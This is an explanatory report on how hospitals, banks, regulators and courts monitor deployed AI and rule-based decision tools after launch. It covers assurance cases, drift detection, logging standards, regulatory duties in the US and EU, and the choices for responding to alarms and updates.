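The team went through the hospital's workflow and asked what would happen if the tool's output were missing, unwanted, late or wrong. They identified eight hazards, four of which they defined more precisely than the developer had. The hospital required that the tool never receive patients' identities, so software had to strip the names from the images and reattach them to the results. This created a new way for a patient to get someone else's result. To prevent this, the hospital's IT staff built a unique link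 for each patient. Each trust connected the tool to its systems differently, so an argument written for one would need rechecking at the others.

Another hazard involved the tool's marker, which points to the most suspicious spot on a slide. In an earlier study, a pathologist correctly judged a slide cancerous, then changed the answer to benign because the marker pointed at healthy tissue. The developer has since added a map of all the suspicious areas, and Jia and colleagues rated the hazard's severity as negligible. They said they would have to raise the rating if pathologists gradually stopped searching the rest of the slide.

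The published case is closer to a plan than a finished argument. Every claim at the bottom of its tree is marked with the diamond for unfinished work, because the evidence was still to come from the wider evaluation and the hospitals' safety teams. The team used its own judgement to rate the risks because it had no figures for how often each hazard occurred. Two of the seven authors had worked for the developer.

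### Five assumptions for a triage tool

Tools for emergency triage are under development, including DAISY, which is at the proof-of-concept stage at York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy. The table below shows part of an assurance case for the hypothetical tool described earlier, with invented thresholds. The top claim is that the tool is safe for nurses to use with adults in this emergency department.

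| Assumption | Monitor | Person responsible | Result that withdraws the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients resemble those in the trial | Weekly comparison of ages, complaints and vital signs | Data analyst | More than 10% of a week's patients fall outside the tested conditions |
| Equipment gives the same readings as in the trial | Notice of every replacement, and a monthly check against a reference device | Equipment manager | A new device goes into use before a side-by-side test |
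| The tool follows the current triage guideline | Version register, checked at every revision | Lead emergency physician | A revision takes effect before the tool matches it |
| A nurse reassesses everyone still waiting after 30 minutes | Question to the nurse in charge at the end of each shift | Head nurse | Reassessment lapses on two shifts in a week |
| Nurses still check facts the tool doesn't receive, such as whether a patient takes blood thinners | Observation of 20 assessments a month, followed by short interviews | Triage trainer | Nurses skip the check in 4 or more of the 20 |

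The argument holds only if all five assumptions are true. If each has a 95% chance of holding for a year, and they are independent, the chance that all five hold is $0.95^5$, or about 77%. The department should therefore expect to withdraw the claim roughly one year in four, even though each assumption looks safe on its own. Withdrawing the claim means the evidence no longer covers present conditions, though the tool may still be working well.

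To find assumptions like these, the department can go through the argument and ask what could challenge each claim once the tool is in use. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) attributes this approach to Hawkins and Ryan Conmy, who use the challenges to decide what to monitor. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which is about robots, adds that each monitor needs a required response and a deadline, because an alarm that comes too late to act on is useless. The department's response might be to return to ordinary triage by the end of the shift.

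Monitors can fail too, for instance because their information is out of date or they raise so many alarms that staff stop reading them. If the trainer misses a month's observations, the department should count that month as a failed check, because the empty record would otherwise look like a month without problems.

### Asking people

Records usually contain some evidence about the first three assumptions, although a phone call is often quicker. Clalit's laboratory staff, for example, could have confirmed that they had a new test kit. Staffing is harder to check, because the roster may list three triage nurses for a night when two of them spent most of the shift in the resuscitation room.

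The tool's data can't show that the last assumption has failed. Suppose the nurses gradually stop asking about blood thinners. The tool still receives the same ages, complaints and vital signs, so its inputs and outputs don't change. The nurses override it less often, because they find fewer reasons to disagree. A dashboard would show a stable system that its users increasingly accept. To find out what has happened, somebody has to watch the nurses work or ask them.

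A small sample is enough to detect a large change. If nurses make the check in 95% of cases, a sample of 20 cases will include 4 or more omissions only 1.6% of the time. If the rate has fallen to 70%, the trainer has an 89% chance of seeing at least 4. People tend to be more careful when watched, so the true rate is probably lower than the observed one, which is a reason to add interviews. The trainer could ask each nurse to describe the last patient they moved up the queue against the tool's advice, and what they had noticed. If hardly anyone can remember such a patient, the nurses may have stopped looking.

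### Handing over unfamiliar cases

Some operating conditions apply to individual patients. The triage tool might have been tested only on adults with one of 60 common complaints and a blood pressure reading less than 15 minutes old. For anyone else, it can abstain, which means it makes no recommendation and hands the case to a nurse.

A few simple rules can handle age, complaint and missing readings, and experience can suggest others. Doctors at the Bern intensive care unit that used BEACON, the warning model whose scores fell as laboratory results went stale, complained of frequent alarms just after admission. Noori and colleagues found that 16.5% of all alarms came in a patient's first hour, at about the same rate whether or not the patient later deteriorated. The unit stopped sending doctors alerts during that hour. This is reasonable as long as doctors are usually at the bedside then,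 which is another assumption about staffing.

Rules can't cover situations that nobody anticipated, so developers also use out-of-distribution detectors, which score how much a new input differs from the training or test data. The safety case that Nirujan and colleagues describe for SMIRK, an emergency-braking system for cars, relies partly on such a detector.

Detectors can be badly wrong about what is unfamiliar. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick et al., 2019) tested models that estimate how typical an image is. Models trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles rated pictures of house numbers as more typical than the animals and vehicles. Researchers have since found ways around that failure, but it shows why a hospital should test a detector on its own unusual cases before relying on it.

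A model's own confidence isn't a dependable substitute. In Kivimäki and colleagues' tests, the tutoring model's confidence stayed at about 90% while its accuracy fell below 60%. Something similar may have happened in a pilot with only 15 patients in Ho Chi Minh City, where a model used pulse waveforms to warn of severe tetanus. Its alerts remained frequent even as patients recovered. Its training data contained few recovering patients, which Noori and colleagues suggest as one possible explanation.

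Even a fairly good detector produces mostly false alarms when unfamiliar cases are rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 patients are unlike those in the trial, and the detector catches 80% of them but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It hands over 16 unfamiliar patients and 49 ordinary ones, and misses 4. If a new virus then makes 300 of every 1,000 patients unfamiliar, the tool hands over 275 instead of 65. The tool should do this, but it gives the nurses more work when they are busiest, so the department needs enough staff to manage without it.

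It can also be unclear whether a case falls within the operating conditions. *CUBICS* (2026) makes this point about driving in rain or at night, and criticises monitors that give only a yes-or-no signal. For the triage tool, "main complaint" is a nurse's summary of what a patient said, and two nurses might summarise the same words differently.

Abstention also depends entirely on recorded inputs. The detector will not flag a patient with a mild headache and normal vital signs. If that patient takes blood thinners and fell down the stairs this morning, but neither fact was recorded, only a nurse who asks will know that the case is unusual.

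### What a hospital has to log

Nobody can check these assumptions later without records of what the tool did. Noori and colleagues propose a standard format called MedLog, which creates a record each time a medical AI model runs. Its nine fields cover:

- the time and identifiers of the event
- the model and its version
- the person or program that used it
- the patient or other subject
- the inputs
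- internal material, such as uncertainty estimates
- the output
- what happened afterwards
- feedback from users

Each record has a stable identifier, so the hospital can add an outcome that becomes known only weeks later. Extra details can also be useful. In Bern, the log included the age of every laboratory result, so the researchers could connect BEACON's falling scores with old lactate tests.

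A log can also show how staff respond to a system, although the reasons aren't always clear from it. Doctors in Bern ordered a lactate test within four hours of 74% of alarms, compared with 60% of similar times without an alarm. The alarms may have prompted the extra tests, or doctors may have noticed the same deterioration on their own.

When a system creates a record matters as much as what the record contains. In the tetanus pilot, the system created a record only when the predicted probability of severe disease passed 50%. Researchers can use that log to study false alarms, but not to find patients whom the model wrongly rated as low risk. The triage tool would need a record for every patient, including those it rated as low urgency and those it handed over.

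Complete logs quickly become large. BEACON recalculated its scores every five minutes and produced 223,840 records for 212 patients. Hospitals can save space by storing pointers to data they already hold, or by keeping detailed records for only a sample of cases. But a sample may include few of the cases where a model does worst. Mount Sinai's no-show model made its worst errors on 2,122 evening appointments out of 2.9 million predictions, and a 1% random sample would have kept about 21 of them.

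None of the nine fields is designed to record how many nurses were free or whether they asked about blood thinners. The department would have to keep dated shift reports and observations separately so that someone could match them to the log. It would also have to decide who may read them. Such logs contain traces of clinicians' behaviour, and nurses who expect to be disciplined for an honest answer may not give one.

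### Objections and replies

People who write an assurance case often want the system to go ahead, and may collect only arguments in its favour. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found that those who prepared the safety case had assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" after 30 years of flying, treated the work as a paperwork exercise and missed the danger.

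Defenders reply that a good case includes a search for evidence against the claim. Dstl's *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021), a guide from the UK's defence research laboratory, suggests that a team that finds no such evidence probably hasn't looked hard enough. It also helps to write down in advance which results would lead the team to withdraw the claim, as in the triage table, because people who like a tool can find reasons to excuse a month of poor results. These safeguards work only if someone without a stake in the system reviews the case and has the authority to reject it.

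A second problem is that little evidence shows assurance cases reduce harm. Paterson and colleagues point to successful use in several industries, but those industries also have strict inspections and long experience of accidents, so it is hard to isolate what the assurance cases contributed. They describe the published uses of AMLAS as evidence that it can be applied, and are still evaluating how well it works. The University of Oxford's *Study shows AI can be safely deployed in NHS prostate cancer diagnosis* (2026) reports on the use of Paige Prostate on biopsies from more than 1,000 men. The tool found some suspicious areas that were difficult to spot, and in a small number of cases the findings changed the treatment options. But the study evaluated the tool, so it can't show whether writing a safety case made hospitals' use of it safer.

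A direct test would compare departments that use the same tool with and without an assurance case, but it would need to be very large because serious harm is rare. A smaller trial could measure how quickly each department notices a planned change, such as a new oximeter. Until such trials are done, the best argument for a case like the triage fragment is that it takes little effort. The table fits on a page, and it gives the equipment manager a reason to tell someone about the new oximeter. A full case takes much more effort, and Dstl advises matching the effort to the risk.

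The hardest objection to answer is that an assurance case can't include assumptions nobody thought of. Few hospitals in 2018 would have listed "no new respiratory virus" as a condition for using a sepsis model. A broad assumption, such as "patients resemble those in the trial", helps because it can fail for reasons nobody foresaw. It would have failed in March 2020, and it would also fail if a nearby children's hospital closed and its patients came to this one instead.

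Listing a danger doesn't guarantee that anyone will test for it properly. BEACON's developers anticipated the problem with stale test results, but their check didn't show how serious it was.

For dangers that nobody listed, a hospital has to depend on signals it can notice without knowing what to look for, such as overrides and complaints. Mayo Clinic researchers came across a change in mask policy, which they hadn't been looking for, when they asked why staff were overriding an isolation alert. The department can add each discovery to its list. It can also ask experienced nurses, ideally before they retire, what they check that isn't among the tool's inputs.

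## Who must monitor, and what follows an alarm

A hospital that writes an assurance case chooses its own monitors and limits. Regulators also impose some duties, which depend on the field and on how the judgement was encoded. As of December 2026, US bank regulators give detailed but non-binding advice, medical device makers have some binding duties, and lawyers are responsible for each document they file but not for a tool's accuracy over time.

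### Credit models at US banks

On 17 April 2026 three US bank regulators replaced the 2011 guidance on model risk with a new text known as SR 26-2. They were the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The OCC bulletin announcing SR 26-2, *Model Risk Management* (2026), also withdrew 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models.

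The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* describes monitoring as checking whether a model still performs as expected, given possible changes in a bank's products, clients, data or markets. If it doesn't, the bank may need to adjust the model, rebuild it or apply an overlay (a manual adjustment to the model's output). The same principles apply to models bought from a vendor, even if the vendor keeps the code secret.

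For models that rely heavily on expert judgement, the regulators also recommend comparing outputs with real outcomes to evaluate the quality of that judgement. Suppose an underwriter believes that two years in the same job halves the risk of default, and developers build this into a model. The bank can check the belief against defaults on its loans instead of asking a second underwriter, although it will see outcomes only for the applicants it accepted.

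However, SR 26-2 leaves out much of the encoded judgement that banks use. It excludes rule-based software that always gives the same answer for the same inputs, unless a statistical, economic or financial theory underlies the rules. It also excludes generative AI, such as language models, and agentic AI, which can act on its own. The regulators expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than \$30 billion in assets.

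Some systems may therefore fall outside it at every stage. In the LoanPASS product, for example, generative AI drafts the rules and the finished rules are deterministic, so neither part is clearly covered. The regulators still expect a bank's general risk management to cover such tools.

SR 26-2 sets no enforceable standards, and examiners won't criticise a bank just for departing from it. They can still act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. A few binding rules exist elsewhere. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender may use age as a predictive factor in a credit-scoring system only if the system meets several conditions. For example, the lender must periodically revalidate the system and adjust it as needed to keep its predictive power.

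### The framework for bank examiners

In November 2026 the OCC published *Super Intelligence*, guidance for its own examiners on the kinds of AI that SR 26-2 leaves out. The title uses the Trump administration's term for AI, which covers ordinary AI systems and doesn't imply that they are smarter than people.

The framework has 16 components, including performance monitoring, human oversight and accountability. Its main principle is that a bank could need stronger controls where a failure would do more damage, however simple the technology. For example, the OCC says a simple rule-based agent that can start payments could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents.

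| How the judgement is encoded | SR 26-2 (April) | Examiners' framework (November) |
|---|---|---|
| Written rules | Mostly excluded | Relevant if the rules control an agent |
| Model fitted to past decisions or outcomes | Covered | Mainly left to SR 26-2 |
| Language model given guidelines | Excluded | Main focus |

The OCC's framework creates no new duties. According to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it.

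Banks may still feel some pressure to monitor, because examiners ask about AI and a bank may have to describe its monitoring to them. Tolomia (2026), citing a Reuters report, writes that the OCC and the Federal Reserve now ask about AI in every routine examination, mainly to gather facts. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, and their umbrella group has published questions that its members' examiners may use (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). Nobody has shown how much difference this pressure makes.

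### Medical devices in the United States

When Lebovitz and colleagues studied the bone-age tool in 2019, each improvement to such a tool needed another round of approval. Under a law passed in December 2022, a manufacturer can now ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to authorise a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The FDA's 2024 guidance divides the plan into a description of the intended changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

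For example, a plan for the bone-age tool might allow retraining on images from new X-ray machines if the new version reaches a stated accuracy on a fixed set of tests. It wouldn't allow the manufacturer to turn the tool into a predictor of adult height, because that is a different use. Like an assurance case, a plan covers only what somebody foresaw.

These plans let manufacturers update their models, but they don't ensure that anyone notices a decline. Manufacturers and hospitals must report certain deaths and serious injuries linked to a device. A gradual loss of accuracy can go unreported because a doctor who misses a diagnosis may not connect it with the software. Some hospital software isn't legally a device. Under a 2016 law, a tool that gives clinicians recommendations can fall outside the definition if they can independently review the basis for each one and the tool meets other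 conditions.

The FDA is still working out how to measure how well AI devices perform in use. In November 2026 the head of ECRI, a US patient safety non-profit, announced an FDA contract to help develop a way of evaluating AI devices in hospitals over time. ECRI now also accepts reports about AI through its existing network for reporting device problems. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) notes that ECRI's head gave no timetable, contract value or names of participating hospitals.

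Oversight may shift further from approval to monitoring. Rad AI's *Medical AI Is Already In Hospitals. Who Is Watching Its Safety?* describes a petition to replace repeated review of updates to certain radiology tools with continuing oversight. The FDA has sought public comment on the petition. Rad AI sells radiology software, so it has an interest in the outcome. The change would make monitoring more important because outside reviewers would check fewer updates before they reached patients.

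### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places a broader duty on the provider of a high-risk system, usually the company that developed it. The provider must collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life, following a written plan. The organisation using the system must also monitor it and report problems to the provider. If that organisation has reason to think the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the authorities.

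The Act applies differently in each field:

- In medicine, it treats AI as high-risk if the AI is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside assessment under EU device law. Tools for triaging emergency patients are also on the high-risk list.
- In credit, the list includes systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness or give them credit scores. Banks can meet much of the monitoring duty through the internal controls that financial law already requires.
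- In justice, it includes systems that courts use to research or interpret facts and law, or to apply the law to a case. A law firm's own research tool is not normally included.

Like the US bank guidance, the Act can leave out simple rules. Its preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people, so Robodebt's averaging might well have fallen outside it, although it did great harm.

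The original text set a start date of 2 August 2026 for the listed uses, including credit and justice, and 2 August 2027 for AI in medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. Organisations should check the amended text before relying on the 2024 timetable.

The Act also requires users of high-risk systems to keep automatically generated logs for at least six months. Six months may be too short to detect a loss of accuracy. A lender that checks for default after a year needs to keep the original prediction and inputs for at least that long to compare them with the outcome.

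### Courts and lawyers

Courts and bar bodies mostly regulate the lawyer who uses a tool. In US federal courts, Rule 11 requires anyone who signs a filing to make a reasonable check that its legal claims rest on existing law or a serious argument for changing it. A lawyer whose software relies on an overruled precedent can't simply blame the software. In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm \$5,000 over a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented.

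The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, from 2024, advises lawyers to understand what generative AI tools can and can't do, and to keep that knowledge current. How carefully they should check an answer depends on the tool and the task. The opinion is advisory, because state authorities set the binding rules of professional conduct.

People carrying out these duties catch errors one document at a time. A lawyer who corrects the same outdated tenancy rule in ten drafts protects those ten clients, but later drafts will contain the same error unless the lawyer also tells whoever maintains the tool.

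The Wisconsin Supreme Court came closer to addressing change over time in *State v. Loomis* (2016). It allowed judges to consider a commercial risk score called COMPAS when sentencing, but required written warnings with it. One warning is that such tools need constant monitoring and adjustment as populations change. Judges can't tell from this warning whether anyone has done the monitoring.

### What hospitals do in practice

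Harvey (2026), in *Sharp focus*, says the UK, the EU and the US moved more of their oversight of medical AI from approval to real-world use during 2026. He argues that patients will benefit only if somebody enforces the monitoring and pays for it. The evidence on what hospitals do now is limited and mostly discouraging.

*AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) reports that a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments found none that reported a formal way for clinicians to oversee the system after launch. Yesil doesn't name the review or its authors, and the review has proved hard to trace, so the finding remains unconfirmed.

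Even if the figure is right, it doesn't support the article's claim that monitoring after launch was "entirely absent". Researchers who write about building and testing a model may not describe who supervises it later. The sample is also small. Even if the 12 studies were a random sample of all deployments and reported everything, up to about 22% of deployments could have formal oversight, at the 95% confidence level. Some hospitals do act on problems after launch. For instance, a University of Michigan committee switched off the sepsis alerts, and Clalit monitored its inputs.

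Better-documented sources also suggest monitoring is patchy. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Research Reveals Gaps in Oversight of Artificial Intelligence for Radiology* (2025) reports that about a quarter of US hospitals used FDA-cleared imaging AI in 2022, with little comprehensive piloting or monitoring. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) describes a deployed system whose operators combine clinician feedback, technical monitoring and controlled experiments. It also notes that working examples of governance are still rare compared with proposals.

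Many hospitals also lack a baseline for how a device affects patients. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Lunde (2026) could link only 34 of the devices the FDA had cleared by December 2025 to a registered prospective trial. Three had been tested on outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. A hospital can monitor a device's accuracy without such a trial, but will find it harder to judge whether a loss of accuracy affects patients.

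Hospitals may not be able to rely on doctors to notice when an AI tool gets worse. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) describes a randomised study that tested this. Researchers gave 48 physicians an AI that classified heart sounds, then lowered its reliability in steps from 90% to zero. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to 58%. Six mentioned unprompted that the AI had got worse, and only 18 said so when asked directly.

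Making physicians form their own opinion before seeing the AI's answer didn't help. In the last step, those who did were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. This was a laboratory task involving one skill, and 38% of the participants were still in training. But the AI deteriorated much more abruptly than most real systems do, which should have made the problem easier to spot.

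Price, the law professor who warned about systems trained at leading hospitals, similarly argues that regulators rely too much on individual clinicians to check each recommendation, according to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026). Clinicians can still supply evidence that dashboards don't show, as the nurses at Michigan did, but an organisation also needs someone whose job is to collect that evidence and look for a pattern.

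### From alarm to repair

An alarm shows that something has changed, but not what to do about it. Hospitals have no agreed level at which they should act. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a review of earlier reviews, lists which measurements should trigger action as an open question. The possible responses also vary widely in cost.

| Response | Main cost | Who can usually carry it out |
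|---|---|---|
| Investigate | Staff time, and further errors while the system keeps running | The organisation using the system |
| Overlay | Wrong adjustments for cases the model still handles well | The organisation |
| Recalibrate | Waiting for recent outcomes, and changed decisions near every threshold | The organisation or the vendor |
| Retrain | More data, fresh testing and a period of relearning for users | Usually the developer |
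| Restrict | Staff to handle the excluded cases | The organisation |
| Withdraw | Staff to handle every case, and the loss of any benefit | The organisation, or the manufacturer through a recall |

Unless the danger is urgent, staff should investigate an alarm before acting on it, because the right repair depends on the cause. If a laboratory has changed its test kit, the hospital may only need to convert the new readings to the old scale. Retraining the model would take longer and might introduce new errors. If a statute has changed, someone needs to edit a rule, and waiting for more outcomes would be pointless.

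Delaying a response to an alarm also causes losses. For the lender whose default rate rose from 5.3% to 10.5% because of borrowers from a failing employer, each month of investigation at 200 loans a month brings about 10 more defaults than the model predicts. Stopping all lending during the investigation would avoid those defaults, but would also turn away about 179 people a month who would have repaid. The lender might do better to phone a few recent applicants in the first week and ask what has changed.

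### Overlays

An overlay is quick because nobody has to change the model. The lender could multiply every predicted risk by two while it works on a permanent repair. But a crude overlay can do a lot of damage if the change affects only some cases.

Suppose the lender refuses anyone whose estimated risk of default is above 8%. Of 1,000 applicants, 250 work for the failing employer and have a 30% risk, while the other 750 have a 4% risk. The model still estimates 5.3% for everyone, so the lender accepts them all. An overlay that raises every estimate to 10.5% corrects the average, but the lender then refuses all 1,000, including the 750 with a 4% risk.

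A better overlay would have staff collect the missing fact by hand, temporarily moving it from $U$ to $X$. If they ask each applicant where they work and refuse the 250 from the failing employer, the lender can safely accept the other 750. This still turns away 175 people who would have repaid, so a loan officer might review the 250 individually.

Overlays also need an end date. If the employer recovers, the doubled risk will be as wrong as the original figure was. An overlay that stays in place for years becomes another piece of encoded judgement, and nobody may remember the reason for it. The lender should store both the model's prediction and the adjusted one, since comparing only adjusted predictions with outcomes would hide that the model is still wrong.

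### Recalibrating and retraining

Recalibration changes the predicted probabilities but normally keeps the ranking of cases. It suits a change that affects everyone in a similar way. In the earlier example of a worsening economy, borrowers rated at 2% defaulted 4% of the time and those rated at 10% defaulted 20% of the time. A standard method converts the old probability $p$ into a new one, $p'$, using

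$$\ln\frac{p'}{1-p'}=a+b\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

With $a=0.94$ and $b=1.06$, the formula turns 2% into 4% and 10% into 20%. The analyst estimates only two numbers, so recalibration needs far fewer outcomes than refitting a whole model. The analyst still has to wait for those outcomes, which may take a year to arrive for loans.

Recalibration can also change many decisions at once. If this lender refuses everyone above 15%, it accepted both groups before recalibration and will refuse the riskier half afterwards. That may be the right decision, but the lender should know about it before the new scores go live. Likewise, a hospital whose alerts double after recalibration has to check whether it has enough nurses to answer them.

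Neither recalibration nor retraining can recover a fact that the system doesn't receive. If the first lender retrains its model on new loans but still leaves out the employer's name, the model will give every applicant 10.5%. The lender has to add the employer to the model's inputs and then collect enough loans with that field filled in.

Retraining can help when the recorded inputs contain the necessary information but their relationship with the outcome has changed in a complicated way. However, Hatherley explains that adding new data sometimes reduces a model's overall accuracy or its accuracy for the worst-served group, and that even the order of the training data can affect the result. The new records may also contain errors that the old model caused, so the developer has to check them before using them as correct answers.

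For a system made of written rules, the equivalent of retraining is editing the rules and rerunning old cases, much as MYCIN's builders did. A language model that works from written guidelines may need only new guidelines. But if the vendor replaces the model, the same guidelines can produce different answers, so the organisation has to repeat its tests.

### Restricting or withdrawing a system

If a system has become unreliable for some cases, the organisation can keep using it for the rest. A hospital could stop using a risk model for patients on one ward while it investigates an alarm there. This works only if staff can identify the affected cases from information they have. The lender couldn't stop using its model for the failing employer's workers until it began asking applicants where they worked.

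A weakened system may still be better than none. In the earlier hospital example, alerts led to treatment that saved 50 patients out of 1,000. Suppose the model now identifies half as many of the patients who would otherwise die, and treatment saves 25. If the hospital switched it off, those 25 would die, except any that staff recognised and treated without it. The hospital therefore has to compare the model's results, including any harm from false alarms, with what staff would achieve on their own. If staff have lost skill through relying on the system, their performance before it arrived is a poor guide to how they would do now.

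Manufacturers also correct or withdraw products. The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes a study of 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. Sixty of them, or about 6%, accounted for 182 recalls. Errors in diagnosis or measurement were the most common cause, and about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation.

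A recall can mean a correction instead of removal, so these figures don't show how many devices left the market. They also can't show how often devices fail, because an undetected fault leads to no recall. But the early recalls suggest that a hospital should watch a new device especially closely in its first year.

### Who can stop it, and who can restart it

Someone has to be able to act on an alarm, and it's often unclear who. *Beyond the algorithm* (Agyei, 2026) argues that responsibility for monitoring and correcting clinical AI is not always clearly assigned or carried out. A vendor may assume that the hospital will report problems, while the hospital assumes that the vendor is monitoring the model's performance.

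In November 2026 the American Medical Association published a brief that gives physicians, AI developers and health organisations separate responsibilities (Vaidya (2026), in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*). Banks have a similar problem with AI agents. A commentator in American Banker asks whether a bank could immediately name the person, not just a committee, accountable for each agent's performance.

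ECRI's chief executive recommends settling who has authority over a tool before buying it. Health Data Management divides that authority into three decisions, each of which needs an owner: whether to override the tool for a patient, whether to suspend it across a unit, and when it is safe to use again. Staff can practise these steps in drills, which might reveal, for example, that the only person who can disable the alerts doesn't work at weekends.

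*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) gives a radiology example in which a group of senior radiologists, safety staff and system designers can narrow the tool's use, suspend it or demand retraining. Such a group needs access to individual cases, because averages can hide clinically important errors. *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* recommends a named clinical owner as well as a committee. It also argues that the hospital should keep its own record of which version is running and remain responsible for local use, even if a vendor supplies the updates.

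It makes sense to let more people stop a system than restart it. A mistaken pause usually takes up some staff time, if the hospital can manage without the tool for a shift, while a mistaken restart exposes patients to a fault that someone has already noticed. The person who approves the restart should also be reasonably independent. SR 26-2 makes the related point that people who challenge a bank's models need expertise, independence and enough standing in the organisation to get changes made.

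### When users don't know what an update changed

Even a successful repair can leave users unable to understand how or why the update changed the system's behaviour, a problem Hatherley calls update opacity. Suppose a doctor enters a patient's symptoms and gets one diagnosis. A month later, after an update, the doctor enters the same symptoms for another patient and gets a different one. The newer diagnosis isn't necessarily right, and the doctor may have no way of telling which to trust.

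The same thing can happen between hospitals. If two hospitals retrain copies of a model on their own patients, the copies can start to give different results for identical patients. For a doctor who works at both, habits learned at one hospital may be unsafe at the other.

The drop in combined accuracy after an update, described earlier, can happen even when the system itself improves. Suppose a tool is wrong in 200 of 1,000 cases. Experienced doctors have learned which kinds of case it gets wrong and catch 80% of its errors, so 40 remain. An update fixes 150 of the old errors but introduces 50 new ones among cases where the doctors have learned to trust the tool.

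| | Before the update | Just after the update |
|---|---|---|
| Tool's errors | 200 | 100 |
| Familiar errors that doctors miss | 40 of 200 | 10 of 50 |
| New errors that doctors miss | 0 | 45 of 50 |
| Errors that reach patients | 40 | 55 |

The table assumes that doctors catch only 10% of the new errors at first. The tool's accuracy has risen from 80% to 90%, but more errors reach patients. As the doctors learn where the new version fails, the number of errors reaching patients should fall well below 40.

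Hatherley discusses several remedies and argues that each has limits or risks. One is to explain why the two versions gave different answers, and another is to update the system's documentation each time the model changes. Developers can also aim for compatibility, which means training the new version to avoid errors on cases the old one got right. In the example, the new tool keeps 750 of the old one's 800 right answers, or about 94%. Raising that figure would protect doctors' habits but might sacrifice some of the 150 corrections.

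*Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* recommends treating each update as a formal change, with tests set in advance, documented approval and a way to return to the previous version. Returning is safe only if the old version still works in current conditions. If the hospital updated the tool because a guideline had changed, going back would restore the outdated advice.

A hospital can also run both versions on the same recent cases before switching. For a yes-or-no tool, the update in the table would change 200 of the 1,000 answers. Showing doctors some of those cases would teach them more than announcing that accuracy had risen by 10 points. The examples should include some of the 50 new errors, which the doctors' experience will not help them catch.
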